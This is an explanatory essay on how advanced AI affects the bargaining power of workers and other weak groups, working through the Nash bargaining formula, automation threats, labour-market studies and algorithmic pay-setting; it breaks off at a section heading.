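# Advanced AI and the bargaining power of disempowered groups

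## What bargaining power is and how AI can change it

Bargaining power is a party's ability to get a larger share of the value an agreement creates. It depends on what the party would get without an agreement, on its negotiating skill and patience, and on whether it can act together with others in the same position. Artificial intelligence (AI) can change all of these, because an AI system can do a person's job, advise them in a dispute, or monitor them. Most of the research concerns wages, but the same reasoning applies to a customer arguing with an insurer or a government negotiating a loan.

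Some groups already have little bargaining power because they lose much more than the other side if a deal fails. They include low-paid and gig workers, consumers facing large institutions, citizens of unresponsive states, and poorer countries. If a rider turns down an order, a delivery platform can pass it to another rider in seconds, but the first rider still has rent to pay. A bank loses little when one customer leaves. Most citizens of an unresponsive state cannot easily move abroad, and a poor country that turns down a loan may have no other lender.

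Economists have measured how unequal bargaining power is between employers and workers. Monopsony is an employer's power to pay workers less than the value they add because those workers have few other buyers for their work. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) collects 73 studies of how a firm's workforce responds to changes in pay. In a perfectly competitive market, a firm that cut wages slightly would lose everyone. The median estimate implies that a firm that cuts wages by 10% loses about 19% of its workers. Workers stay partly because some places have few employers, jobs differ in ways besides pay that people care about, and workers know about only a fraction of the openings. Caldwell and colleagues think the differences between jobs probably matter most.

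### The Nash bargaining formula

The mathematician John Nash gave the standard rule for dividing a gain between two parties who both do better by agreeing. Take a worker and an employer. Let y be the value of the work, w the wage, b the worker's fallback (what the worker gets if there is no agreement) and d the employer's fallback profit. The rule picks the wage that makes (w − b)^β × (y − w − d)^(1−β) as large as possible. The first bracket is the worker's gain over the fallback and the second is the employer's. Setting the derivative to zero gives

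w = b + β(y − b − d).

The bracketed term y − b − d is the surplus, the amount the agreement yields beyond both fallbacks combined, and β is the worker's share of it, between 0 and 1. Economists often call β alone "bargaining power". This is narrower than the ordinary sense, because a worker with a small β can still do well if their fallback is excellent.

As a base case, suppose the work is worth 100, the worker could get 40 elsewhere, the employer earns nothing from an empty post, and the two split the surplus equally. The surplus is 60, so the wage is 40 plus half of 60, or 70. The extra 30 is the worker's rent, the part of pay that exceeds what the worker could get elsewhere. If the work were worth less than what the worker and employer could get without a deal, combined, no wage would suit both sides and there would be no job.

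A party with a good fallback can get more from a deal without being the better negotiator. Kudoh (2025), in *Labor Economics B*, gives the example of two firms dividing 100 yen from a joint project, where one of them could earn 60 yen without it. The firms are therefore bargaining over only 40 yen. If the other firm has no alternative, an equal split of the 40 leaves the first with 80 and the second with 20.

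| Change from the base case | y | b | d | β | Wage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0.5 | 70 |
| Worker adds more | 120 | 40 | 0 | 0.5 | 80 |
| Worker has a better alternative | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.5 | 80 |
| Worker has a worse alternative | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 60 |
| Employer can earn 20 without the worker | 100 | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 60 |
| Worker bargains better | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0.6 | 76 |

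The equal split is a convention that probably overstates workers' share. Mengano (2025), in *Trends in Worker Bargaining Power*, notes that models generally assume it, but estimates β from company and payroll data at about 17% in the United States and 25% in France. The American figure covers only listed companies that report wages, and both estimates depend on a model of how productive each firm is. With β at 0.17, the base-case wage is about 50.

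Which kind of AI would help a worker most depends on β, the worker's bargaining power. Each extra unit of productivity, y, raises the wage by β, while each extra unit of the worker's alternative, b, raises it by 1 − β. At an equal split, the two raise the wage by the same amount. When β is 0.17, a tool that makes the worker 20 units more productive adds 3.4 to the wage, and one that improves the worker's alternative by 20 units adds 16.6. People with very little bargaining power therefore gain little pay from becoming better at their jobs.

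β depends partly on patience. In the standard model of haggling, two sides take turns making offers, and whatever they are dividing loses value with each round of delay. Suppose each round reduces that value by 5% for the employer and by 20% for a worker with bills due. If the employer makes the first offer, it keeps about 83% and the worker gets 17%, even if they are equally skilled negotiators. This split matches Mengano's American figure, though Mengano's data don't show that patience is the reason.

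The formula also has a weakness in b, the fallback. Skillman (2022), in *The Nash bargaining solution in labor market analysis*, points out that the formula's two established game-theoretic justifications do not support the common practice of treating outside job offers as the fallback. In the base case, if neither side earns anything during the dispute, two equally patient parties would split the 100 evenly. The worker gets 50, so a threat to leave for a job paying 40 is not credible, and the other job affects the wage only if it pays more than 50. On this view, savings or a strike fund may matter more than another offer, because they support a worker during the dispute. Skillman also justifies the formula with a model of job matching, so it is still usable, but it shows the direction in which pay would move and does not predict anyone's actual pay.

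### Where AI enters

The value y is what this worker adds, which is easy to confuse with output per worker. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, used telephone operators to show the difference. A million long-distance calls had once needed several thousand operators, but needed only a few dozen by the time he wrote. Calls per operator rose as the number of operators fell, and would become infinite when that number reached zero.

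Recent models show the same gap. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI always raises average output per worker, but the wage falls if AI can replace labour easily enough. The paper places the ease of replacement at which this happens outside the range of existing estimates. Those estimates describe past technology, so they offer little reassurance about machines that can do much more of the job. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) separates workers by their relation to AI. People who both use AI and help to build it gain throughout, while those whom AI can replace see their wages fall during the transition and recover only afterwards. The design of AI also matters. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) warns against focusing too much on AI that matches human abilities, when many of the most powerful systems are quite unlike people. A system that does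 something no person can do is less likely to reduce the value of what people contribute.

AI can strengthen a worker's fallback by helping them find more job openings, or weaken it by automating other jobs they could take. A care assistant whose own job is safe still loses bargaining power if the office jobs they could have taken disappear, and loses more if the former office staff start applying for care work.

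The employer's fallback d rises when a machine could fill the post. This automation threat can cut pay even if the employer never buys the machine. Consumers face a similar threat when a company's AI handles complaints so cheaply that the company can afford to let disputes drag on.

Skill and information affect the remaining term, β. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) sees a chance that language models will give expert help to people who cannot now afford it, but he observes that AI mostly empowers those who have access to it, who generally already have advantages. The other side can use the same tools. An employer that can work out from data how little each applicant would accept has no reason to offer much more.

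### What the formula leaves out

It has two parties in it, with fixed fallbacks, and they keep their word. Real bargains often break all of these conditions.

Workers can raise their wages by acting together, even if none of them becomes more productive or finds a better job. Suppose an employer with ten workers could replace any one of them and still make a profit of 50 on that job. Then d is 50 for each worker who bargains alone, and the wage is 45. If all ten refuse to work at once and the employer cannot find ten replacements, d drops to zero and the wage rises to 70.

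Some losses fall on people who are not part of the negotiation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that each save money by automating, while the workers they lay off spend less, which reduces other firms' sales. Workers who win severance pay slow automation at their own firm, but they cannot correct the damage to other firms, because those firms are not party to the deal. In the model, a pact among all the firms does not hold either.

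Coercion works by making the weaker party's fallback worse. If an employer or official can punish refusal, so that b drops from 40 to −20, the surplus in the base case doubles from 60 to 120, but the wage falls from 70 to 40. A bigger surplus therefore doesn't show that the weaker party is doing well, and the worker's agreement is little evidence that the bargain was free. Lazar distinguishes "power to", the ability to get things done, from "power over", the ability to make someone do what they otherwise would not. A party with power over another can harm or benefit them directly, alter their options, or shape what they believe and want. Lazar's examples of automated systems, which help to allocate welfare, visas and loans, often involve no bargaining, because the applicant is simply given a decision.

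AI can also make promises less reliable. An employer might offer staff a share of future savings if they help to train the system that will replace them. Once the system works, the employer no longer needs them, and they can rely on the promise only as far as a court or a still-functioning union can enforce it. The problem is worse between a citizen and a state, because the state that makes the promise also runs the courts.

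Formal power is power that the law grants, such as a vote, while actual power comes from being able to withhold, disrupt or fight. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* hypothesises that democratic institutions rest on actual power. Industrial states needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes and serve in wars, which gave people leverage because they could refuse. This hypothesis is plausible but unproven, and the essay concedes that there is no single accepted theory of what caused democracy. Two arguments about AI, the intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment, start from the premise that states will stop depending on people in this way. The National Interest's *When the Robots Rise* describes two possible outcomes, in which elites either capture the democratic process for their own purposes or drop the pretence of democracy.

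### Why income is the wrong measure

A group can grow richer while losing bargaining power. Suppose AI doubles the value of the work in the base case from 100 to 200, while the worker's share of the surplus halves to 0.25. The wage rises from 70 to 80 but falls from 70% to 40% of the value of the work, and the worker has less bargaining power in the next negotiation.

The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, is an unreliable gauge of bargaining power. In the United States it fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, but Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, show that wages can rise when the labour share falls. The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per unit of labour, so wages rise if automation raises output per unit of labour proportionally more than it lowers the share. They estimate that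 a 1% fall in the American labour share raises wages by about 2.4%, and that the falling share accounted for roughly 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

Autor and Kausik, however, model a competitive economy in which no employer has power over pay. They say that if the labour share fell because firms used market power or extracted rents, they would expect wages to fall too. Mengano attributes the changes over the same decades to a shift in power towards employers. In Mengano's model, worker bargaining power in the United States peaked above 30% in the 1980s and fell to 15% in the 2010s, which explains around 85% of the recent changes in unemployment and the labour share. Unemployment fell in the model because firms hire more workers when labour is cheaper. So neither more jobs nor higher pay shows that workers have gained bargaining power, and a falling labour share does not show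 that they have lost it.

### The working horse

In 1900 the United States had more than 21 million horses and mules, six times as many as in 1840. By 1960 it had three million. The economist Wassily Leontief used this decline to warn about human work, and Conversable Economist (2016) quotes a 1982 passage in which he doubted that labour would remain the "principal factor of production".

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how new technology increased demand for horses for a long time. A horse towing a canal boat could move 50 times the load it could pull in a cart, and demand for transport grew to match. Railways cut the number of coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. Yet employment of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because passengers and goods still had to get to and from the station. The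 internal combustion engine was different because it improved until it could do nearly everything a horse did.

Comparative advantage did not save horses. In the essay's example, a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, and a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50. The horse is relatively better at ploughing, because it gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage for each acre while the tractor gives up 10. An owner of both should therefore use the horse to plough and the tractor to haul. But the horse's ploughing frees the tractor to haul only 10 more ton-miles a day, and if that haulage earns less than the horse's daily upkeep, the owner is better off without the horse.

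Turchin, who studies why societies break down, points out that horses had great physical power but no social power. In the formula, their β was always zero. Even when horses were indispensable, they received only their keep, and when y fell below the cost of that keep, they had no other claim on anyone.

Leontief himself wrote in 1979 that "human beings are not horses," since they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. Porter (2016), in *Jobs threatened by machines*, quotes his joke that if horses could have voted, they might have got "the necessary appropriation from Congress." Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, add that people can own capital, that they can revolt, and that they want some services from other people, which sustains demand for human work.

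These differences are real but uneven. Capital gives its owner a fallback that does not depend on a job, but Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5% of the wealth. The vote gives people formal power, while the ability to revolt gives them actual power, and AI may change a revolt's chances of success. American men without college degrees have been able to vote, but their real wages have still stagnated since the late 1970s. Turchin blames this more on a decline in workers' power than on technology. Mengano also finds that technology played only a small part in the decline of workers' bargaining power in France, but most of that loss was in skilled, non-routine jobs, which fits poorly with the comparison of workers to discarded workhorses.

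### Partial and near-complete automation

The railway and the engine illustrate partial and near-complete automation. Under partial automation, machines take over some tasks or jobs, and employers still want people for the rest. A worker's b then comes mainly from other jobs, and the worker can gain or lose through any term in the formula. Under near-complete automation, machines can do nearly all work for less than it costs to employ a person. The other jobs have gone as well, so b is whatever property, family or the state provides, and there is little or no surplus left to divide. Because β multiplies that surplus, skill at negotiating gains a worker little or nothing. The economist Patrick Francois expects the health of such a society to depend on how it manages relations between those who own the key inputs and those who own only their labour.

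In late 2026 automation is partial and advancing fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the testing organisation METR, reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long human testers take to do them. That length doubled every four months in METR's original results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models' judgment lags behind, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. Everyday work is also messier than tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates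 that at an 80% success rate, task lengths projected from benchmarks are 33 times what OpenAI sees in its internal work and 41 times what Google sees. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) nonetheless forecast that during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress, AI will reach the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human AI researchers than give up its automated ones. That would be near-complete automation of one occupation, but care homes and building sites would still need human workers.

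## Wages when an employer can automate the job

The threat of automation can lower a worker's wage even if the employer never automates. In the base case, the work is worth 100, the worker's fallback is 40 and the wage is 70. Suppose a machine could now do the same work for 75. If the talks fail, the employer installs it and keeps 25, so the employer's fallback d rises from 0 to 25 and the surplus shrinks from 60 to 35. The wage falls to 57.5, but the employer still hires the worker, because hiring leaves a profit of 42.5 and automating leaves 25.

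The wage keeps falling as the machine gets cheaper. When the machine costs 55, the wage is 47.5. At 40, the worker no longer earns any rent, meaning pay above what they could get elsewhere. Below 40, the employer hires nobody, because the worker would do better elsewhere than by matching the machine's price.

If m is the machine's cost, and m is below y, then d equals y − m and the Nash formula becomes

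w = b + β(m − b).

The wage no longer depends on y, the value of the work. If better software lifts the output of both the worker and the machine from 100 to 120, the wage stays at 57.5 and the employer keeps the extra 20. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* reaches a harsher result because workers in its model have no bargaining power. The wage of people whom AI can perfectly replace equals the price of AI.

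The threat of automation lowers wages most for workers who were earning large rents. When workers' bargaining power, β, is 0.17, Mengano's estimate for the United States, the base-case wage is about 50, and the threat of a machine costing 75 lowers it only to about 46. Workers with little bargaining power have less rent to lose, and AI hurts them mainly by removing the other jobs they could take.

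AI can also raise the wage. Suppose it cannot do the job alone but raises the worker's output to 130, and other employers want people who can use it, so the worker's fallback rises to 60. The wage is then 60 plus half of the remaining 70, or 95, which is 73% of the value of the work. If the fallback had stayed at 40, the wage would have been 85. The worker would still have earned more than before, but their share of the value would have fallen from 70% to 65%.

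The wage gain lasts only while the employer needs a person to do the job. If a later version of the same AI can produce the 130 of output by itself for 75, the wage drops from 95 to 67.5, less than the worker earned before AI arrived.

### When the threat is credible

All of this assumes that an employer's fallback lowers the wage even when the employer would rather not use it. A good objection is that an employer who makes 42.5 by hiring and 25 by automating would be foolish to carry out a threat to automate, and the worker may know it.

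Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that the effect of an outside alternative depends on why the parties want to settle. They analysed two versions of a game in which the sides take turns making offers. If both sides fear that the talks could collapse for good, each side's fallback is what it would get after a collapse, and the calculation above is right. If they only dislike delay, each side's fallback is what it earns while the dispute lasts. An alternative elsewhere then changes the deal only if it is better than what that side would otherwise get from the deal. Economists call this the outside option principle.

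On that principle, the base-case wage is 50, not 70, if neither side earns anything during the dispute, as Skillman's criticism of the formula implied. The employer already keeps 50, so it can't credibly threaten to switch to a machine that would leave it only 25 or 45. Once the machine costs less than 50, the employer can credibly demand more, and each further drop of 1 in the machine's price lowers the wage by 1.

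| Machine's cost | Employer's profit from automating | Wage if talks may collapse | Wage if only delay is costly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No machine | 0 | 70 | 50 |
| 75 | 25 | 57.5 | 50 |
| 55 | 45 | 47.5 | 50 |
| 45 | 55 | 42.5 | 45 |
| Below 40 | Above 60 | No job | No job |

The two accounts disagree about when pay falls. In one, it starts to fall as soon as a machine that could do the job becomes conceivable, while in the other it holds steady for years and then drops quickly. Neither is obviously right for a typical workplace. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (2026) examines a seller who can choose among buyers and finds that the principle holds only with extra assumptions, including that the seller does not approach a buyer hoping the talks will fail. An employer looking for an excuse to automate would violate the equivalent assumption.

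AI may also be a stronger threat than a robot of the same cost. A factory robot takes months to order and install, so it earns the employer nothing during a dispute, whereas software may be running the same week. If the machine costing 75 can work during the dispute, the employer earns 25 in the meantime and the worker earns nothing. An equal split of the remaining 75 would give the worker 37.5. That is less than the 40 available elsewhere, so the employer pays 40 and the worker loses the whole rent, even on the account in which only delay is costly.

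### Evidence that the threat lowers pay

Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, add the threat of automation to a standard model of job search. Firms pay to advertise vacancies, job seekers spend time looking for them, and when a firm and a candidate meet, they bargain over the wage. A firm that fails to fill a post may automate it, which gives the employer a fallback when bargaining. The worker's share of the surplus does not change (Leduc and Liu (2020), in *Robots or Workers*, fix it at one half), so the whole effect comes through the employer's fallback, as in the base case.

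In the model, automation is most profitable when the economy is strong. The threat of automation therefore grows when low unemployment would otherwise let workers ask for higher pay, which holds wages down in booms.

The San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), a short account of the same research, estimates how much automation has reduced the labour share. Leduc and Liu fitted the model to American data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity from 1985 to 2018. In the model, if automation had stayed at its long-run average, the labour share would have been about 59.5% at the end of 2018, rather than the actual figure of about 56%. The share had been about 63% in 2000, so automation accounts for roughly half of the fall. The option to automate weakens workers' bargaining power in the model but also raises employment, because firms are more willing to advertise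 a job if they can automate it when nobody suitable applies.

This evidence comes from a model, though. Leduc and Liu infer the amount of automation partly from changes in productivity and the job market, so they could mistake the effects of something else for the effects of employers' threat to automate.

Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, combined the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, with an index of how easily machines could do each occupation. Arnoud found that the threat of automation lowered wages in more automatable occupations, even where firms had not adopted the technology, and that additional experience raised pay by less in those occupations. The effect was larger where unions were stronger, which fits the formula because union members have more rent to lose. But the index describes occupations, not what anyone said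 in a pay negotiation, and automatable occupations may have had other troubles, such as foreign competition.

In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) studies German manufacturing between 1997 and 2018, when the average employer paid workers 79 cents for each extra euro of value they added. Byambasuren compared regions by how heavily their industries used robots. Employers might have bought robots because local workers had become expensive or scarce, so Byambasuren predicted each region's exposure to robots from robot use in other rich European countries. More exposure increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs, but only in areas of East Germany with weaker unions.

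The two studies disagree about unions. A union can win rents that an employer's threat to automate then puts at risk, but it can also stop the employer from using that threat. American and German unions plausibly differ in which effect is larger. Both studies find that workers can lose pay because of machines their employer has not bought.

### Why automation reaches well-paid jobs first

In the base case, the worker accepts a pay cut and keeps the job. But pay often cannot fall. A licence, a union contract or a norm may set it, or the employer may pay above the going rate so that staff work hard and stay. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) studies what happens in these cases.

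In one model of automation, the economy consists of tasks, and a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Some tasks pay rents, meaning wages above what the workers could get elsewhere. Suppose two jobs need the same skills, but one pays 40, which these workers can get anywhere, and the other pays 54. If a machine could do either job for 50, the firm keeps the worker in the first job and automates the second, saving 4. The displaced worker moves to a job paying 40 and loses the rent of 14.

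The economy as a whole is 10 worse off, because it has spent 50 on a machine to free a worker whose labour is worth 40 elsewhere. The firm compared the price of the machine with the wage, not with what the worker would add in another job. If the worker could have offered to stay for 49, both sides would have gained and the job would have survived. The threat of automation therefore lowers pay when wages are flexible and eliminates jobs when they are rigid. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that the waste disappears when firms and workers can bargain efficiently over both pay and jobs.

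If machines take the jobs that pay rents, then within a group of similar workers, those near the top of the pay range should lose most. This pattern would distinguish the theory from a general fall in demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the prediction with American data from 1980 to 2016 and found that, within detailed demographic groups, automation lowered wages most between the 70th and 95th percentiles.

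They also looked for the lost rents. Rents can't be observed directly, so they used several signs: industries and occupations that pay similar people more, jobs whose holders take a large pay cut after losing them, and jobs that people rarely quit. By these measures, groups exposed to automation moved out of high-rent jobs faster than other groups did. These workers lost jobs that had paid about 35% more than they could earn elsewhere.

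By their estimates, automation explains 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980. Lower demand for the exposed groups' work accounts for 42 of those percentage points, and lost rents account for the other 10. In the Nash formula, most of the loss came through the fallback, because the wages these workers could earn in ordinary jobs also fell. The cost savings from automation would have raised the economy's overall productivity by 3% over the 36 years, but replacing workers who were expensive only because of their rents cancelled 60 to 90% of that, leaving a gain of between 0.3% and 1.3%.

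The productivity figure depends heavily on the rents being real. If a job pays well because it is unpleasant, or because it attracts people with abilities not recorded in the data, then replacing an expensive worker is not wasteful. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjust for working conditions, and their two methods agree, but hidden ability is hard to rule out. The estimates also concern welding robots and clerical software, which mostly displaced people without degrees.

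### Why one firm's workers cannot stop it

*The AI Layoff Trap* gives a different reason for excessive automation, based on a model in which each firm's layoffs reduce other firms' sales. In the paper's illustrative example, a worker costs 100 and AI does the same task for 30, so the firm saves 70 by automating. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so each automated task reduces the industry's sales by 35. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that automated loses 3.5 of these sales and its rivals lose the other 31.5.

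Each task is harder to automate than the last, so each firm stops when the extra difficulty costs 66.5, which is the saving of 70 minus its own lost sales of 3.5. If the ten firms decided jointly, they would subtract all their lost sales, 35 in total, and stop when the extra difficulty costs 35. Acting separately, they automate about 1.9 times as much as would be best even for their owners. More competition increases the excess because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales, while a monopolist would not over-automate.

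Workers who bargain with one of the ten firms cannot stop the excess automation, because the 31.5 in lost sales falls on their employer's rivals. Accepting lower wages only delays when automation becomes profitable. An agreement among the firms fails because each firm does better by automating, regardless of what the others do. In the model, the only policy that prevents the excess is a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that rivals lose.

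It is unclear how much this matters outside the model. The basic version assumes that owners spend none of their income on the industry's products. If they spend some, the problem is smaller but remains. An industry that sells mainly abroad, or to people in other lines of work, would also lose few customers by laying off its own staff.

### Technology or policy

Mengano estimates that American workers' bargaining power was 16% in the 1960s and about the same in the 2010s, although machines became far more capable in between. This is a reason to doubt that machines weakened American workers. Bargaining power did decline in France, but Mengano finds that technology played only a small role, as did trade, competition and outsourcing. Most of the French decline occurred among men, who had started with more than twice the bargaining power of women.

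This is strong evidence against automation being the main cause of what happened, but weaker evidence against the claim that the threat of automation lowers wages. Mengano measures β, the worker's share of the surplus, and in Leduc and Liu's model the threat lowers wages while β stays the same. Byambasuren adds that a threat affects a whole region or industry. Mengano's comparison of firms by the technology they use can therefore miss it, since workers at a firm without robots may be just as worried. Mengano calls the evidence on causes suggestive.

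Mengano's account and Acemoglu and Restrepo's could both be right, because Acemoglu and Restrepo explain the gaps between groups of workers and Mengano explains the division between workers and firms. Their findings on who lost are harder to reconcile, since the French workers who lost in Mengano's study were mostly skilled, while American automation hit less educated workers.

The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that the labour market's problems have very little to do with technology. It thinks AI is unlikely to threaten wages and jobs directly and could raise living standards, provided that governments restore the balance of power between employers and workers. It also argues that unemployment has been too high for decades and that governments can reduce it regardless of what machines can do.

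Policy and technology are less separate than this dispute implies. In the formula w = b + β(m − b), technology sets m, the machine's cost, while labour law and benefits influence β and b. Strengthening workers' bargaining position raises the wage more when machines are expensive, and very little when m is close to b. A policy that pushes b above m ends the job. The OECD study *Automation and occupational wage trends* finds that if American union coverage had stayed at its 1984 level, pay in highly routine occupations might have kept pace with pay in low-wage ones until 2015 instead of falling behind. But according to the study, such gains may increasingly lead to job losses in the occupations that machines can do. EPI's case looks strong for the past four decades, but it will weaken if AI becomes a cheap substitute for most of what these workers do.

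### How wages can rise while the labour share falls

The average wage rises even as labour's share of output falls, if output per worker grows fast enough. If automation raises output per worker from 100 to 130 and cuts labour's share from 60% to 50%, the average wage rises from 60 to 65.

The effect of cheaper AI on wages depends on how easily firms can replace people with it. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, AI raises both the wage and the labour share if replacement is hard, and cuts the wage if replacement is easy enough. In between, the wage rises but output rises faster, so the labour share falls. The paper places existing estimates in this middle range.

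The threat of automation lowers the labour share with no such benefit. When a machine costing 75 cuts the base-case wage from 70 to 57.5, the worker's share of the value falls from 70% to 57.5%, but output stays at 100 because the employer hasn't installed the machine. A fall in the labour share is therefore stronger evidence of lost bargaining power when productivity is growing slowly. American productivity growth slowed from the mid-2000s, and the San Francisco Fed reports that wages stagnated while the labour share fell. This is consistent with workers losing bargaining power, though weaker unions or employers' larger market shares could have contributed to that loss, as could automation.

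Autor and Kausik, who think the falling labour share raised American wages, also studied eleven other rich countries. The labour share in those countries rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, and they estimate that this held wage growth back by about 6%. Their calculation assumes competitive markets, so it cannot show whether workers there had become better at bargaining.

### Generative AI since 2022

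The threat of automation should lower pay while workers keep their jobs, and actual replacement should lower employment. Researchers have looked for both effects since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, usually by comparing occupations with different levels of exposure, meaning how much of the work AI can do or already does.

The best-known evidence concerns workers being replaced. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software company. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other jobs, after controlling for changes that affected each firm as a whole, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were mostly in occupations where AI automates work rather than assists people, and pay changed much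 less than employment did.

Household surveys give a less certain picture. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. One study it covers found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the Current Population Survey, and another found that employment and total pay grew on average in more exposed sectors. Exposed occupations tend to be sensitive to the economy, so a slowdown can look like an effect of AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a more recent decline among young workers in the Current Population Survey. The size of the decline is compatible with the payroll figures, but the two sources define jobs differently and cover different periods.

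*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, provides evidence of a threat. It tracks 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and measures their exposure to AI by how people actually use Anthropic's Claude. After 2023, real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7%, with no detectable change in employment. Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay.

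Falling pay with stable employment fits the threat of automation. But pay fell by 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and not detectably among top earners, the opposite of what we would expect if the threat mainly takes away rents (pay above what workers could earn elsewhere). Perhaps low-paid workers lost fallback jobs, or something other than AI slowed their pay growth. The result also conflicts with the payroll records, which show a change in employment but not in pay. Average pay can mislead when firms stop hiring juniors, because it rises as the lowest-paid workers drop out of the average, even if nobody gets a raise.

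Both kinds of study may miss the main effect if it falls on people whom firms never hired. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports figures from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations that study work. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The projected trend is also a weak benchmark, because white-collar work might not have kept growing at its old pace anyway.

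Huetsch finds that during earlier automation in the United States, firms cut hiring instead of laying people off, because layoffs were costly, and they started cutting before the new technology arrived. Fewer vacancies can weaken the bargaining power of people who already have jobs, because they have fewer other jobs to move to. None of the employment figures measure these alternatives directly. Measuring them would require knowing what employed people could earn if they left.

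New graduates have most clearly lost out so far. In *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), the US Census Bureau found that employment soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points for those whose college subjects were most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. A graduate who takes a worse job for lack of a better one has less to fall back on when bargaining with an employer, whether the cause is AI or a weak job market.

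Employers' own accounts give a reason to doubt that AI has closed off entry-level work in general. The Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarises a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and recruiters by the Strada Institute for the Future of Work. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% reported hiring more entry-level staff in 2025 and 13% reported hiring fewer. The survey counts employers, not jobs, so deep cuts at a few large firms could outweigh many small increases. Executives may also be reluctant to report that they have stopped hiring young people.

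Most of the workers who have gained have some practical experience. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) finds that in the most exposed occupations, extra schooling now adds less to pay than it did before ChatGPT, while an extra year of experience adds more early in a career and less later on. The paper attributes this to AI supplying textbook knowledge cheaply, which makes the judgment people learn on the job more valuable. If other employers will pay for that judgment, these workers have a better fallback as well as a higher wage, as in the example where the wage reaches 95. But workers need a job to gain this experience, and employment has fallen among the people who most need a first one.

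*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) finds that exposure to AI lowered wages overall but benefited less educated workers by helping them do tasks they had lacked the skills for. The benefit shrank as education rose. AI overlapped with the skills of the most educated workers, such as programming, translation and writing, and the paper concludes that this eroded their bargaining power. However, it infers this from wages, which would also fall if demand for their skills fell.

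## Monitoring and pay-setting by algorithm

An employer who knows how little each worker would accept can lower pay without automating anything. Suppose three people do the same job and each adds 30 an hour in value. The first would work for as little as 12 an hour, the second for 15 and the third for 18. An employer who can't tell them apart has to offer everyone the same wage, so hiring all three takes a wage of 18 and costs 54 an hour. An employer who knows each person's minimum can offer 12, 15 and 18, which costs 45. The 9 saved comes out of the workers' rents, which are their pay above the minimum they would accept. The first worker loses 6 and the second loses 3.

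The work is worth as much as before, and nobody's fallback has changed, but the employer no longer has to share the surplus, so β, the workers' share, is zero. Kala (2025) compares this kind of pay with first-degree price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer the most that customer would pay.

Individual offers can also create jobs. If each worker added only 20 an hour, an employer posting a single wage would do best to offer 15 and hire two people, for a profit of 10. Hiring all three at 18 would reduce the profit to 6. With individual offers, the employer would hire the third person too and raise its profit to 15. The third worker would gain a job but earn no more than the minimum they would accept, and the first worker's pay would fall from 15 to 12.

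Real employers have to estimate these minimums. A platform can do this by varying its offers and recording which ones each worker refuses. When the work is worth 30, offering the second worker 14 instead of 15 saves 1 if the worker accepts but loses a profit of 15 if the worker refuses. An employer with rough estimates should therefore offer a bit more than the estimated minimum, and better data shrinks that margin. Workers could turn down acceptable offers to seem more demanding, but those who need the money for rent can't do that for long.

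### How software manages work

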